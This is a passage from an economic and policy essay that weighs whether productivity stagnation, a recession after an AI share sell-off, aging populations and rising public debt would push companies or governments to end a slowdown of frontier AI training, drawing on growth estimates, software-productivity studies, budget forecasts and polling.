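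The rounded figures below come from official statistics, except those for China, which are World Bank estimates.

| Economy | Measure | Yearly growth before the 2008 financial crisis | Yearly growth since |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | TFP | About 1.5% | About 0.5% from 2007 to 2019, 1.3% in 2024 |
| Euro area | Output per hour | A little over 1% | A little over 0.5% |
| United Kingdom | Output per hour | About 2% | About 0.5% |
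| Japan | Output per hour | Nearly 2% | Nearly 1% |
| China | TFP | 2.8% | 0.7% from 2009 to 2018 |

Stagnation is clearest in Britain and the euro area, where output per hour fell by almost 1 percent in 2023. Britain's official forecaster no longer expects a full recovery, and in November 2025 cut its forecast of productivity growth from 1.3 to 1 percent a year. China's economy is still growing quickly, but mostly because of investment, and economists disagree about its total factor productivity because they disagree about its GDP. The problem is mildest in the United States, home to most of the companies that would have to slow down.

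### Estimates of AI's effect on growth

The best-known low estimate is by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects (20 percent) by the share of those that firms could profitably hand to AI within ten years (23 percent), the labor cost saved on each (27 percent) and labor's share of the cost (a little over half):

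0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.53 ≈ 0.0066.

TFP would therefore be about 0.66 percent higher after ten years, which is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. In 2024, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other researchers' figures into the same formula and got 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with a median of 0.68. When they instead assumed that AI would affect productivity growth as electricity or the computer had, they got 0.8 to 1.3 points a year.

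Estimates published in 2026 are just as far apart. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares forecasts for Congress, assumed in February that AI would add roughly 0.1 percentage point a year to TFP growth. Anthropic estimated in January that widespread use of its existing models would add 1 to 1.2 percentage points a year to American labor productivity growth for a decade. Anthropic benefits from a high estimate, and it relied on Claude to judge how long each task would have taken without AI.

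People disagree mostly about how many tasks AI will take over and how soon. Acemoglu's 27 percent saving came from experiments with the models of 2022 and 2023, which were far weaker than today's. People also disagree about whether a large saving on one task leads to a large saving on the finished product. Software is the best place to check this because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records.

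### What programmers produce with AI

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. The company measured output by the number of merged pull requests, which are code changes that colleagues have approved, and nearly doubled it in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they first used AI and kept rising with practice. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain, and developers did not undo their changes more often than before.

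Each reviewer also had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and a growing number of reviewers approved changes without comment. The gains were mostly in newer code, with very little in old code. The company gave its staff unlimited use of AI tools, so He and colleagues regard the result as an upper bound for the industry.

A pull request is still some distance from a product that anybody uses. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the whole chain for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They compared each developer who adopted AI with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone) increased their output by very different amounts at each stage:

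| Stage | Output compared with before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent. The number of new apps in four large app stores grew, but total use of new apps did not increase. Either many of the additional apps are poor or customers need time to find them, and the data do not show which. The study does not cover most software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

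People still review, test and launch the software, and extra code is a poor substitute for their work. Economists express this with the elasticity of substitution, which is low when one input cannot easily replace another. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. Suppose that coding and the human work that follows it each account for half the cost of a product, and that AI makes coding unlimited and free. At an elasticity of 0.25, output rises by a factor of

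(1 − 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26.

Even infinite code would yield only 26 percent more software until AI could also do the reviewing and launching.

If developers worked the same hours, the 30 percent rise in releases means that the labor cost of each release fell by about 23 percent. Surprisingly, this is somewhat less than the 27 percent Acemoglu assumed. His estimate of AI's overall productivity gains looks too low mainly because AI can now do many more kinds of work than he allowed for.

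### Growth from models that already exist

A slowdown of frontier AI would leave most of this growth available for years. If existing models could save 23 percent of labor costs on a third of the economy's tasks, instead of the 4.6 percent of tasks in Acemoglu's calculation, TFP would eventually rise by about 4 percent. If firms adopted the models at a steady rate over ten years, that would add 0.4 points a year, nearly as much as average annual TFP growth in the United States between 2007 and 2019. After a two-year slowdown, four-fifths of the gain would remain.

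The company that doubled its pull requests needed nine months of practice to do so, even with every tool already paid for. An insurer or a hospital will probably take much longer. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange the machines.

Better models did help programmers, however. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 percent, and the two kinds of agents brought the increase to 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects followed the launches of major models. They could not separate the effects of three successive models because the company's records did not show which model each developer was using. A future model that reliably reviewed its own work could remove the bottleneck that now holds releases back, and the main economic cost of a slowdown is the wait for such a model.

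The economic cost of a slowdown grows with its length, because a technology raises growth only while it is spreading. Once firms had adopted the existing models everywhere they were useful, growth would fall back to its old rate. That would probably happen during a twenty-year slowdown, but two years would be far too short.

None of the estimates above covers AI that does most scientific research by itself, which could raise growth far more. Amodei's proposed speed limit is meant to slow one kind of such research, AI that improves AI, so the same development could bring both the largest gain and the danger he wants to avoid.

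### How much of US growth comes from AI

Spending on AI already affects the economy more visibly than using it does. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that business investment rose at a rate of 12.7 percent and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4 percent. Computer equipment and software each make up perhaps 2 to 3 percent of GDP, so at those rates they contributed about 1 to 1.4 percentage points of the 3.4 percent growth.

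That range overstates AI's contribution in one way, because American companies import much of the equipment, and imports add nothing to domestic output. James Hamilton calls the net contribution "more modest" (Econbrowser, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3*, 2026). The range also leaves out AI's effect on consumer spending. The left-leaning economist Dean Baker argues that rising share prices, which AI had driven up, were behind much of the growth in that spending (Baker, *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, 2026).

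Estimates of the share are higher for some earlier periods. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that computer equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of growth in the first half of 2025. But when total growth is small, even a modest contribution can make up a large share of it. Growth was only 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*), so a share calculated for that quarter would mean very little.

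If AI investment fell, other industries could use some of the workers and credit it now takes up. Baker notes that businesses in parts of the country cannot find construction workers, and that construction other than data centers has been shrinking since early 2025. Housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters (Wiseman 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Cheaper credit and available workers would eventually help homebuilders, but an electrician who loses a data center job in March may not find work on an apartment block until the following year.

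### The fall in technology shares

The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, set a record on October 6, 2026. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on November 5 the index entered a correction, a fall of at least 10 percent from its peak, and the broader S&P 500 lost 4.4 percent in a day. The Nasdaq fell again on December 4, to 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

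The immediate cause of the November fall in tech stocks was the midterm elections. Voters had backed candidates and ballot measures that would limit data centers, and the Democrats had won both houses of Congress. Analysts at UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30 percent of the data center capacity due in 2028, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Investors also worried about whether AI spending would pay off, and about smaller data center companies that had borrowed heavily before interest rates rose. The cost of insuring the debt of one of these companies, CoreWeave, reached a record.

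Wall Street fell sharply in December, partly because of worries about OpenAI's revenue. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal target, after a muted response to GPT-6.2. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) also attributes the drop to a report that Nvidia would file its quarterly accounts late.

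Neither Reuters nor Xinhua lists the AI companies' own restraint among the causes, and Anthropic's shares rose on the day it delayed its training run. Investors seem to mind a limit on building data centers much more than a short delay in training. This is reasonable, because a company that trains more slowly can still use its data centers to serve paying customers. Investors might react very differently to a slowdown of several years, especially if they had paid for the data centers expecting much better models.

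OpenAI's flat revenue could be a reason to continue a slowdown or to end it. If customers hardly respond to a better model, a company loses little by delaying the next one. But a company that has missed its targets may decide that only a much better model can rescue it.

### From a market fall to a restart

A fall in share prices affects the wider economy partly by reducing consumer spending. Economists commonly estimate that American households cut their yearly spending by about 3 cents for every dollar of stock wealth they lose. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq's companies lost more than $3 trillion in value during trading on November 5. If American households had owned all of those shares, the loss would cut their yearly spending by about $90 billion, or 0.3 percent of GDP. Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the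 International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2025 that a crash like that of 2000 would cost American households $20 trillion. By the same rule, that would cut their yearly spending by $600 billion, or nearly 2 percent of GDP.

Lower investment would add to that. Oreskovic reports that the analyst Dan Ives expects large technology companies to invest more than $1 trillion in 2027. If they cut that by a third, demand would fall by about another 1 percent of American GDP, less the part of the cut that would have been spent abroad. Together, the two effects would be enough to cause a serious recession.

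The economy had weak spots even before December. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market* that inflation-adjusted consumer spending stalled in September. The country lost 6,000 jobs in November after gaining 144,000 in October, although unemployment fell to 4 percent because people left the workforce. The central bank usually cuts interest rates when a recession threatens, but in early December investors put the chance of a rate *increase* that month at about 95 percent. With less help from interest rates, politicians would look harder for other ways to revive investment.

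Lawmakers could then blame a slowdown for a recession it had not caused. A senator from a state with half-finished data centers would hear from builders, suppliers and county governments that had counted on the tax revenue. The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI even without a recession. But American voters had just elected people who promised to restrain data centers, so a lawmaker who wanted to speed up AI again would also be taking a political risk.

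Even pension savers who have never bought a technology share have a stake, since seven technology companies made up about a third of the S&P 500 in 2025 and most retirement funds follow that index or a similar one. A saver who has lost a fifth of a pension two years before retirement would take little comfort from a lower risk of catastrophe in the 2030s. Workers are more divided. Electricians and chip makers would want the spending back, while office workers who expect AI to replace them might be glad of the delay, though a recession would make them more afraid of losing their jobs.

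The people who control the slowdown today would feel such a downturn first, because they own shares in the AI companies. A restart could also help them almost immediately, since share prices can rise on the day a company announces the training run, while a vaccine laboratory has to wait for the finished model.

Whether the rise would last depends on why the shares had fallen. Training a better model would not lower interest rates, reduce local opposition or relieve a shortage of electrical transformers. A better model might help if investors had lost confidence in AI's future revenue, though OpenAI released one that autumn and its revenue stayed flat.

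### Would AI development start again?

A collapse in investment could also have the opposite effect and leave nobody able to pay for a restart. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, the pseudonymous wolajacy argues that AI advances through cheaper chips and growing investment. Chips get cheaper steadily, but investment depends on momentum, the price of debt and the mood of investors, who are easily frightened. A pause would therefore probably lead to an AI winter, a period when funding dries up, as it did in the 1970s and late 1980s. wolajacy opposes a pause for this reason, believing that never building superintelligence would be worse than taking a moderate risk of extinction.

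Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters think. She compares worrying about such a long halt to being on fire and refusing to let others put out the flames for fear of never being warm again.

Both claims can be true, since funding could disappear for ten years and then return. After the dot-com crash, the Nasdaq took 15 years to regain its peak, yet people used the internet more every year. Earlier AI winters began because the technology disappointed its backers. A slowdown would stop companies from improving a product that already brings in tens of billions of dollars a year, so investors would have much better reason to come back than they did after those winters.

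Nuclear power is a better precedent for wolajacy's argument. After 1978, American utilities went about thirty years without ordering a new reactor, although the technology worked. They could burn coal and gas instead, reactors kept getting more expensive, and suppliers and skilled workers left the industry. Frontier training, however, gets cheaper. If the price of computing power halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $250 million in five years and about $60 million in ten. Chips would improve more slowly if AI companies stopped buying them, but even if the price fell half as fast, the run would cost $250 million in ten years. One rich company or a small government could pay for that without raising money on the stock market.

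A company can also plan its own restart. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving describes a pause in which a company moves its researchers to safety work and products, and resumes training if its rivals do not also pause. The company would keep its staff and revenue, so the pause need not cause an AI winter. But a company in financial trouble would be tempted to conclude early that its rivals were not cooperating.

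Financial pressure to resume would probably be strongest in the first year or two, while companies still owed money on data centers they had built for bigger models. Once the weakest companies had gone bankrupt and investors had accepted their losses, fewer people would have a financial stake in a restart. But buyers could then get the bankrupt companies' chips cheaply, and some might care less about safety than the previous owners. The military reasons to resume would also remain, and a government worried about China would not need private investors to fund the work.

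### Verdict on stagnation and recession

Weak productivity lasts for decades and will certainly be present during a slowdown, but the countries it hurts most have little control over frontier AI. At first, raising productivity would depend only slightly on better models, because firms have barely begun to use the ones they have. Weak productivity is therefore a poor reason to end a slowdown of a few years. It becomes a stronger reason after a decade or more, particularly for governments that need growth to service their debts.

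A recession is much more likely to end a slowdown early. The United States has had 12 since 1948, which implies about a 15 percent chance that one starts in any given year, 2 percent within six weeks, 28 percent within two years and 80 percent within ten. A recession caused by a collapse in AI shares would most affect the people whose consent the present slowdown depends on. American recessions since the Second World War have lasted about ten months on average, barely long enough to train a model and put it to use, but executives might hope that resuming training would raise their company's share price before the model was finished.

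A better model would do little to end most recessions, and governments could support incomes and construction without it. A voluntary slowdown could still collapse if one company in financial trouble resumed training and its rivals followed. A law would hold up better because struggling companies would first have to persuade Congress to change it, and its members would have just won election by promising to restrain data centers.

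## Aging populations and public debt: long-range projections

Populations will keep aging for decades, whereas recessions usually end within a year or two. As populations age, each retiree depends on fewer workers, and governments often borrow to cover the shortfall. If people believe that better AI could make those workers much more productive, or do some of the work itself, a long slowdown of frontier AI will look expensive.

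### Fewer workers for each retiree

The figures below, rounded from United Nations population projections, show the number of people aged 20 to 64 for each person aged 65 or over.

| Economy | 2025 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| European Union | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Japan | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| South Korea | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| China | 4.3 | 1.8 |

This is only a rough guide to workers per retiree, since many people under 65 have no job and about a quarter of Japanese people over 65 do. But it is more reliable than most forecasts for 2050, because everyone who will be 25 or older by then is already alive.

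Suppose a government pays each person over 65 half the average wage and funds this by taxing the wages of everyone aged 20 to 64. China has 4.3 people aged 20 to 64 for each person over 65, so the tax would have to be about 12 percent today (0.5 ÷ 4.3). It would rise to about 28 percent in 2050. In South Korea it would rise from about 16 to 38 percent.

### Debt forecasts

Assuming current law stays in place, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expects US federal debt to rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 120 percent in 2036, above the record of 106 percent in 1946. Social Security and the major health programs will cost an extra 1.4 percent of GDP a year by then, according to the tables in CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026).

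U.S. federal debt is projected to reach 175 percent of GDP by 2056, with yearly interest costs rising from 3.2 to 6.9 percent of GDP, according to CRFB's *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO’s Long-Term Outlook*. *An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook* (Auerbach and Gale, 2026) puts the debt at 211 percent if Congress extends temporary tax cuts and maintains government services, which is probably closer to what Congress will do.

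In its *2024 Ageing Report*, the European Commission projected spending rather than debt. It expected total spending on pensions, health care, long-term care and education to rise only from 24.4 percent of the EU's GDP in 2022 to 25.6 percent in 2070. The projected increase is small mainly because many member states have already raised retirement ages or made future pensions smaller relative to wages. Governments can reverse such reforms, as France showed in late 2025 when it suspended an increase in its retirement age.

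The International Monetary Fund projected in October 2025 that the world's public debt would pass 100 percent of GDP by 2029, the highest level since 1948. It also expected China's debt to pass 100 percent before the end of the decade.

### How growth affects debt

Let *d* be debt as a share of GDP, *r* the average interest rate the government pays and *g* the growth rate of GDP, including inflation. Let *p* be the primary deficit, which is the deficit before interest payments. The debt ratio then changes each year by

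(*r* − *g*)/(1 + *g*) × *d* + *p*.

If *r* equals *g*, the first term is zero and debt rises by the primary deficit. The table starts with debt at 100 percent of GDP and a primary deficit of 3 percent, slightly more than the 2.6 percent CBO expects for 2026.

| Interest rate | Growth | Rise in debt in the first year | Debt after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.0 points | 130% of GDP |
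| 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.0 points | 120% of GDP |
| 4.0% | 4.5% | 2.5 points | 125% of GDP |

Debt would still rise if AI added a percentage point to growth, which is near the top of the range of estimates. If growth reached 10 percent a year and the interest rate 7 percent, debt would almost stop rising. If the interest rate also reached 10 percent, debt would rise by 3 points a year, as in the first row.

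Growth can also reduce the primary deficit, an important benefit that the formula leaves out. Whether it does depends on how governments use the extra revenue.

### The claim that AI will rescue public finances

The Trump administration forecasts economic growth of 3 percent a year, while others assume 2 percent, and expects the deficit to halve over ten years instead of doubling. According to the Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026), AI appears to be a significant part of the administration's reasoning, along with tariffs and lower interest rates.

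Independent estimates are less hopeful. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon 2025) gives the Penn Wharton Budget Model's "very preliminary" estimate that AI could reduce deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035. That is less than 2 percent of the more than $20 trillion in deficits that CBO expects over those years. In 2026 the think tank Third Way applied CBO's budget rules to Penn Wharton's growth figures and got a similar figure, about $435 billion. Both estimates are probably too low because, like Acemoglu's, they rest largely on experiments with older models.

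CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios* (2023) estimates the effect of a larger productivity boost from any source. If total factor productivity (TFP) grows half a percentage point a year faster than expected, debt in 2053 is 137 percent of GDP, compared with 181 percent in the main forecast. If TFP grows half a point a year slower, debt reaches 228 percent.

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, applied a newer version of that analysis to CBO's latest forecast and varied who receives the extra income:

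| Extra TFP growth a year | Who receives the extra income | Debt in 2056 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 175% of GDP |
| 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to present income | 136% |
| 0.5 points | The richest fifth | 126% |
| 1 point | The richest fifth, as owners of capital | 126% |
| 1 point | The richest fifth, from both work and capital | 81% |

The debt ends up smaller than it is today only in the last row. In the second row, 30 of the 39 points of improvement come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only 2 come from higher revenue relative to GDP. The saving therefore depends on Congress letting public services and existing retirees' incomes grow more slowly than other people's incomes. Dynan and colleagues think the improvement may be partly illusory, because for decades Congress has kept revenue, and most spending outside the largest benefit programs,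 roughly constant relative to GDP.

The saving also builds up slowly. If it grows roughly with the square of time, starting the boost two years late would reduce it by about 5 of the 39 points by 2056, and starting ten years late would reduce it by about 22. A slowdown of frontier AI would reduce the saving by less, because existing models would still provide some of the growth.

### Why much of the gain could disappear

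Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, are more optimistic about the size of the boost. They estimate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut yearly deficits from about 6 to 2 percent of GDP. But they think side effects such as higher interest rates, longer lives, lower taxes on labor and an arms race in military AI could cancel more than half of the improvement.

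Interest rates usually rise with growth because companies want to borrow more and households save less. CBO expects an increase in TFP growth to raise rates by about the same amount. Dynan and colleagues calculate that if rates did not rise, debt in the second row would be another 12 points lower. AI might attract foreign savings, which would hold rates down, or it might require so much investment in data centers and power plants that rates rise further.

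Pensions often follow wages. In the earlier example, retirees receive half the average wage, so if AI doubled wages, it would also double pensions, and the tax rate needed to fund them would stay the same. Germany's system is similar, because the government adjusts pensions each year mainly in line with wages. In the United States, only a new retiree's first payment follows wages, and later increases follow prices. Faster growth therefore helps the American budget more, but it does so because older retirees' pensions fall further behind wages.

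Longer lives also increase public spending. An American who reaches 65 lives about 20 more years on average, so one extra year raises the cost of that person's pension by about 5 percent. Across Social Security, which costs 5.2 percent of GDP, that would eventually add about a quarter of a percent of GDP a year. *The fiscal frontier* (2024) estimates that by 2044, AI's effects on mortality, health costs and productivity could raise the yearly deficit by as much as 1 percent of GDP or lower it by as much as 1.5 percent. The cures that would be the best reason to end a slowdown could therefore increase public debt, though few people would reject them for that reason.

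Revenue from taxes on labor would fall if AI replaced workers. The Budget Lab at Yale modeled rapid AI-driven growth with a smaller share of income going to workers, and found that federal revenue would rise by $216 billion in 2030, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). CBO expects a deficit of $2.2 trillion that year. Martha Gimbel, who directs the lab, told Fortune (2026) that AI was unlikely to be "some kind of free, infinite money tree". In the lab's most optimistic scenario, with strong productivity growth and no mass unemployment, debt would level off as a share of GDP, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026).

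### New taxes and later retirement

Supporters of the rescue claim could reply that governments can change their taxes. Growth is the same in the last two rows of the Dynan table, but debt is 45 points lower when the extra income comes from work as well as capital. Dynan and colleagues assume a tax rate of about 15 percent on extra capital income and 25.9 percent on the mix of work and capital income. If Congress taxed the extra capital income at the higher rate too, it could eliminate much of that difference in debt.

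Higher taxes on capital would discourage some investment, and owners could move their money abroad unless governments acted together. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood favor a consumption tax instead, which owners of capital would pay when they spent their gains. Governments could also take shares in companies, but officials might use them for political ends.

Later retirement is the most direct way to offset the cost of longer lives. Denmark links its retirement age to life expectancy and will raise it to 70 by 2040. If AI keeps people healthy for longer, more of them will be able to work at 70.

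These replies show that AI could help public finances a great deal if governments made the right changes, but governments can make most of those changes during a slowdown. A tax on AI profits would already raise money from existing models, and a later retirement age does not depend on AI.

### Too few workers

Aging would create a need for AI even in a country with no debt, because a smaller share of the population would be of working age. In February 2026, CBO projected 2.4 million fewer working-age Americans in 2035 than it had projected a year earlier, because of lower birth rates and lower immigration, according to Fortune (2026).

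Companies respond to such shortages by automating. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo compared how fast countries' workforces aged with how many industrial robots they installed. Aging alone accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in robot installation between countries. They traced the effect to a shortage of middle-aged workers, who do most of the manual work in factories. Automation was greatest in industries that relied heavily on these workers and had more tasks robots could do.

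This suggests that aging hurts an economy less than a simple count of workers implies. In an earlier paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo found no sign that GDP per person had grown more slowly since 1990 in countries that aged faster. But the robots in their data weld car bodies and move parts, and a slowdown of frontier AI would not restrict such robots. South Korea, whose workforce will shrink fastest of the five economies, already has about one industrial robot for every ten manufacturing workers.

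Care work is harder to automate. Japan's health ministry estimated in 2024 that the country would need about 570,000 more care workers in 2040 than it had in 2022. The government has spent years subsidizing robots that lift residents, help them walk or alert staff when someone gets out of bed.

Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka used differences in those subsidies between prefectures to study how robots affected nursing homes. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), they found that robots made care work easier, and that homes that adopted them employed more care workers, mostly on flexible contracts, and had less trouble keeping staff.

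In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright described a nursing home that tried a lifting machine, a robotic seal and a small humanoid robot. The staff soon stopped using the lifting machine, partly because moving it from room to room took too long. The robots also needed people to set them up, clean them and watch over them. Wright studied only one home, but his account helps explain why the subsidies have not ended the shortage.

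More capable general models might eventually control a robot that could safely bathe a frail person, a benefit of frontier AI that existing models cannot yet provide. Engineers would still have to build a strong, gentle and affordable machine, and companies might train specialized AI to control it instead. Dynan and colleagues expect AI-enabled machines to do more of this work over time, but they expect demand for human care to remain high.

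### When slow strain becomes sudden

Debt can rise for decades without an emergency because investors keep lending. But they may come to doubt that a government can repay and demand higher interest, which makes the debt grow faster and gives them more reason to doubt. If a government owes 100 percent of GDP and its average interest rate rises by two percentage points, its debt grows by about two more points of GDP a year. Japan owes more than 200 percent, so the same rise would eventually cost it at least twice as much. The added cost builds gradually as the government replaces maturing bonds with new ones at higher rates.

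Several rises in government bond yields in 2026 were warning signs. In July, worries about Japan's public finances pushed its 10-year yield, the interest rate investors demand to lend for ten years, to 2.81 percent, according to News On Japan's *Japan's Long-Term Rate Briefly Hits 2.81%, Highest in 30 Years*. In September it reached 3.115 percent, while the American 10-year yield briefly exceeded 5.2 percent, about a percentage point above CBO's February forecast for the year. News On Japan's *Japan's Long-Term Interest Rate Climbs to 3.115%, Highest in 30 Years* attributes the September rise in Japan's yield mainly to expensive oil and fears of inflation.

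By late November, Japan's 10-year government bond yield was back in the 2.6 percent range. Gehrke (2026) reported in *JGB 10-Year Yields Slip Toward 2.6% as 40-Year Yields Lag* that the fall came amid a decline in AI and chip shares. Investors often buy government bonds when they sell shares, so a collapse in AI stocks, which would hurt companies most, could briefly make it cheaper for governments to borrow.

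A bond crisis moves much faster than AI development. On September 23, 2022, the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. The yield on 30-year bonds rose by more than a percentage point within days, and the Bank of England started buying bonds on September 28 to stop the panic. The government soon abandoned most of the tax cuts. Greece's crisis developed more slowly, but the country still received its first rescue loan only about seven months after its government admitted in October 2009 that the deficit was far larger than reported. A company might train a new model in seven months, but the model could not have raised much tax revenue by then.

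A promise of future growth might not calm investors either. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that if people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save, so interest rates rise before the growth arrives. If that is right, a government that restarted frontier training to reassure its creditors could at first face higher borrowing costs.

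Another kind of emergency can be predicted years ahead. CBO expects Social Security's retirement trust fund to run out in 2032, according to American Action Forum's *CBO Projects Troubling Long-Term Budget Outlook*. The program could then pay only what it collects, and benefits would fall by roughly a quarter. A ten-year slowdown that began in 2027 would still be in force, and its opponents could blame it for the shortfall. But Congress could prevent the cut with a single law, as it did in 1983, when the fund was months from running out.

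Budget forecasts could make a slowdown politically difficult much sooner. If a government's forecast already counts on growth from AI, a slowdown would increase the projected deficit as soon as it began. CBO assumes only a small boost, but its former director Douglas Elmendorf, one of Dynan's coauthors, told The Center Square that he would assume a bigger one. If CBO agreed, its official estimate of a slowdown law could show hundreds of billions of dollars in added debt, years before the government lost any revenue.

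### Verdict on aging and debt

Populations are certain to age during any slowdown, and will keep aging after all but the longest slowdowns end. Aging is also more widely shared than most of the other needs because it affects both the United States and China, so their governments might agree to relax a slowdown together rather than one withdrawing alone. A sudden debt crisis is much less predictable and would probably hit one country or region at a time.

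Managing public debt depends only weakly on frontier AI. Even under optimistic growth projections, most governments would still face choices about taxes, pensions and retirement ages, which they can make without a new model. In a bond crisis, a new model would arrive too late to help. Relieving the shortage of care workers depends more on better AI, but robots that could do the work also require advances in hardware.

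Aging is therefore unlikely to end a slowdown of a few years. Over twenty years, it could become one of the strongest arguments against renewing the slowdown, especially in countries where voters face higher taxes and smaller pensions while companies promise machines that can make up for the shortage of workers.

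## Who invokes these needs, and what surveys show

Americans who oppose slowing AI down mainly cite rivalry with China. In surveys, most Americans want AI to develop more slowly and fewer than half consider it very important that the United States lead, but a company can restart training without asking the public.

### Who argued from which need

President Trump made the rivalry argument most bluntly. In September he told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" and blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz reports that Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks have argued that regulation could make the United States lose its lead. The administration also has a budgetary reason to want fast progress, since its deficit forecast appears to depend on growth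 from AI.

Amodei shares the fear of China and wrote in September that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". But he thinks that if both countries accepted a speed limit, each would lose "relatively little strategic advantage", according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side able to deter the other.

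Amodei also has personal reasons to want cures quickly. He wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago, but he still wants to slow down. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests heavily in AI, drew the opposite conclusion in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". People who want stricter rules reply that the capabilities that speed up drug discovery also make biological weapons easier to build. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a nonprofit that advocates caution, sets out this argument.

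The Chinese government responded to the American campaign by attacking its motives. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests. The two governments can still cooperate on smaller matters. Amodei praised the White House for taking steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. China's economic plans for AI concentrate on using it widely. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for AI in factories, hospitals and public services, and existing models could handle most of these uses.

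In Europe, the main argument has been weak productivity. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who wrote a report on competitiveness for the European Commission, called for a pause in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems two months before the Commission proposed delaying them.

### What each side stands to gain

Amodei's critics doubt that his proposals are disinterested. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters, and was describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf argues that every proposal would benefit Anthropic, partly because rivals would have to adopt tests and audits it already performs.

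Amodei answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, or a large part of its lead, for its mission. Both men may be right. A delay by Anthropic alone helps its rivals, while a slowdown that applied to everyone would tend to protect the leading company, which by Karpf's account was Anthropic.

Karpf has a similar worry about the outside evaluators. AI companies pay so well that an evaluator with a desk at Anthropic may hope to be hired there, and so might hesitate to object if the company restarted training.

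Opponents of regulation have money at stake too. In 2025 Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to back candidates who favor light rules for AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who want stronger rules. Safety groups depend on donors who consider AI dangerous rather than on investors, and several commission polls to support their cause.

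### Slowing down is more popular than stopping

AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organization NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults on September 24–28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent said AI was developing too fast in the United States, 8 percent said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said it was developing too fast.

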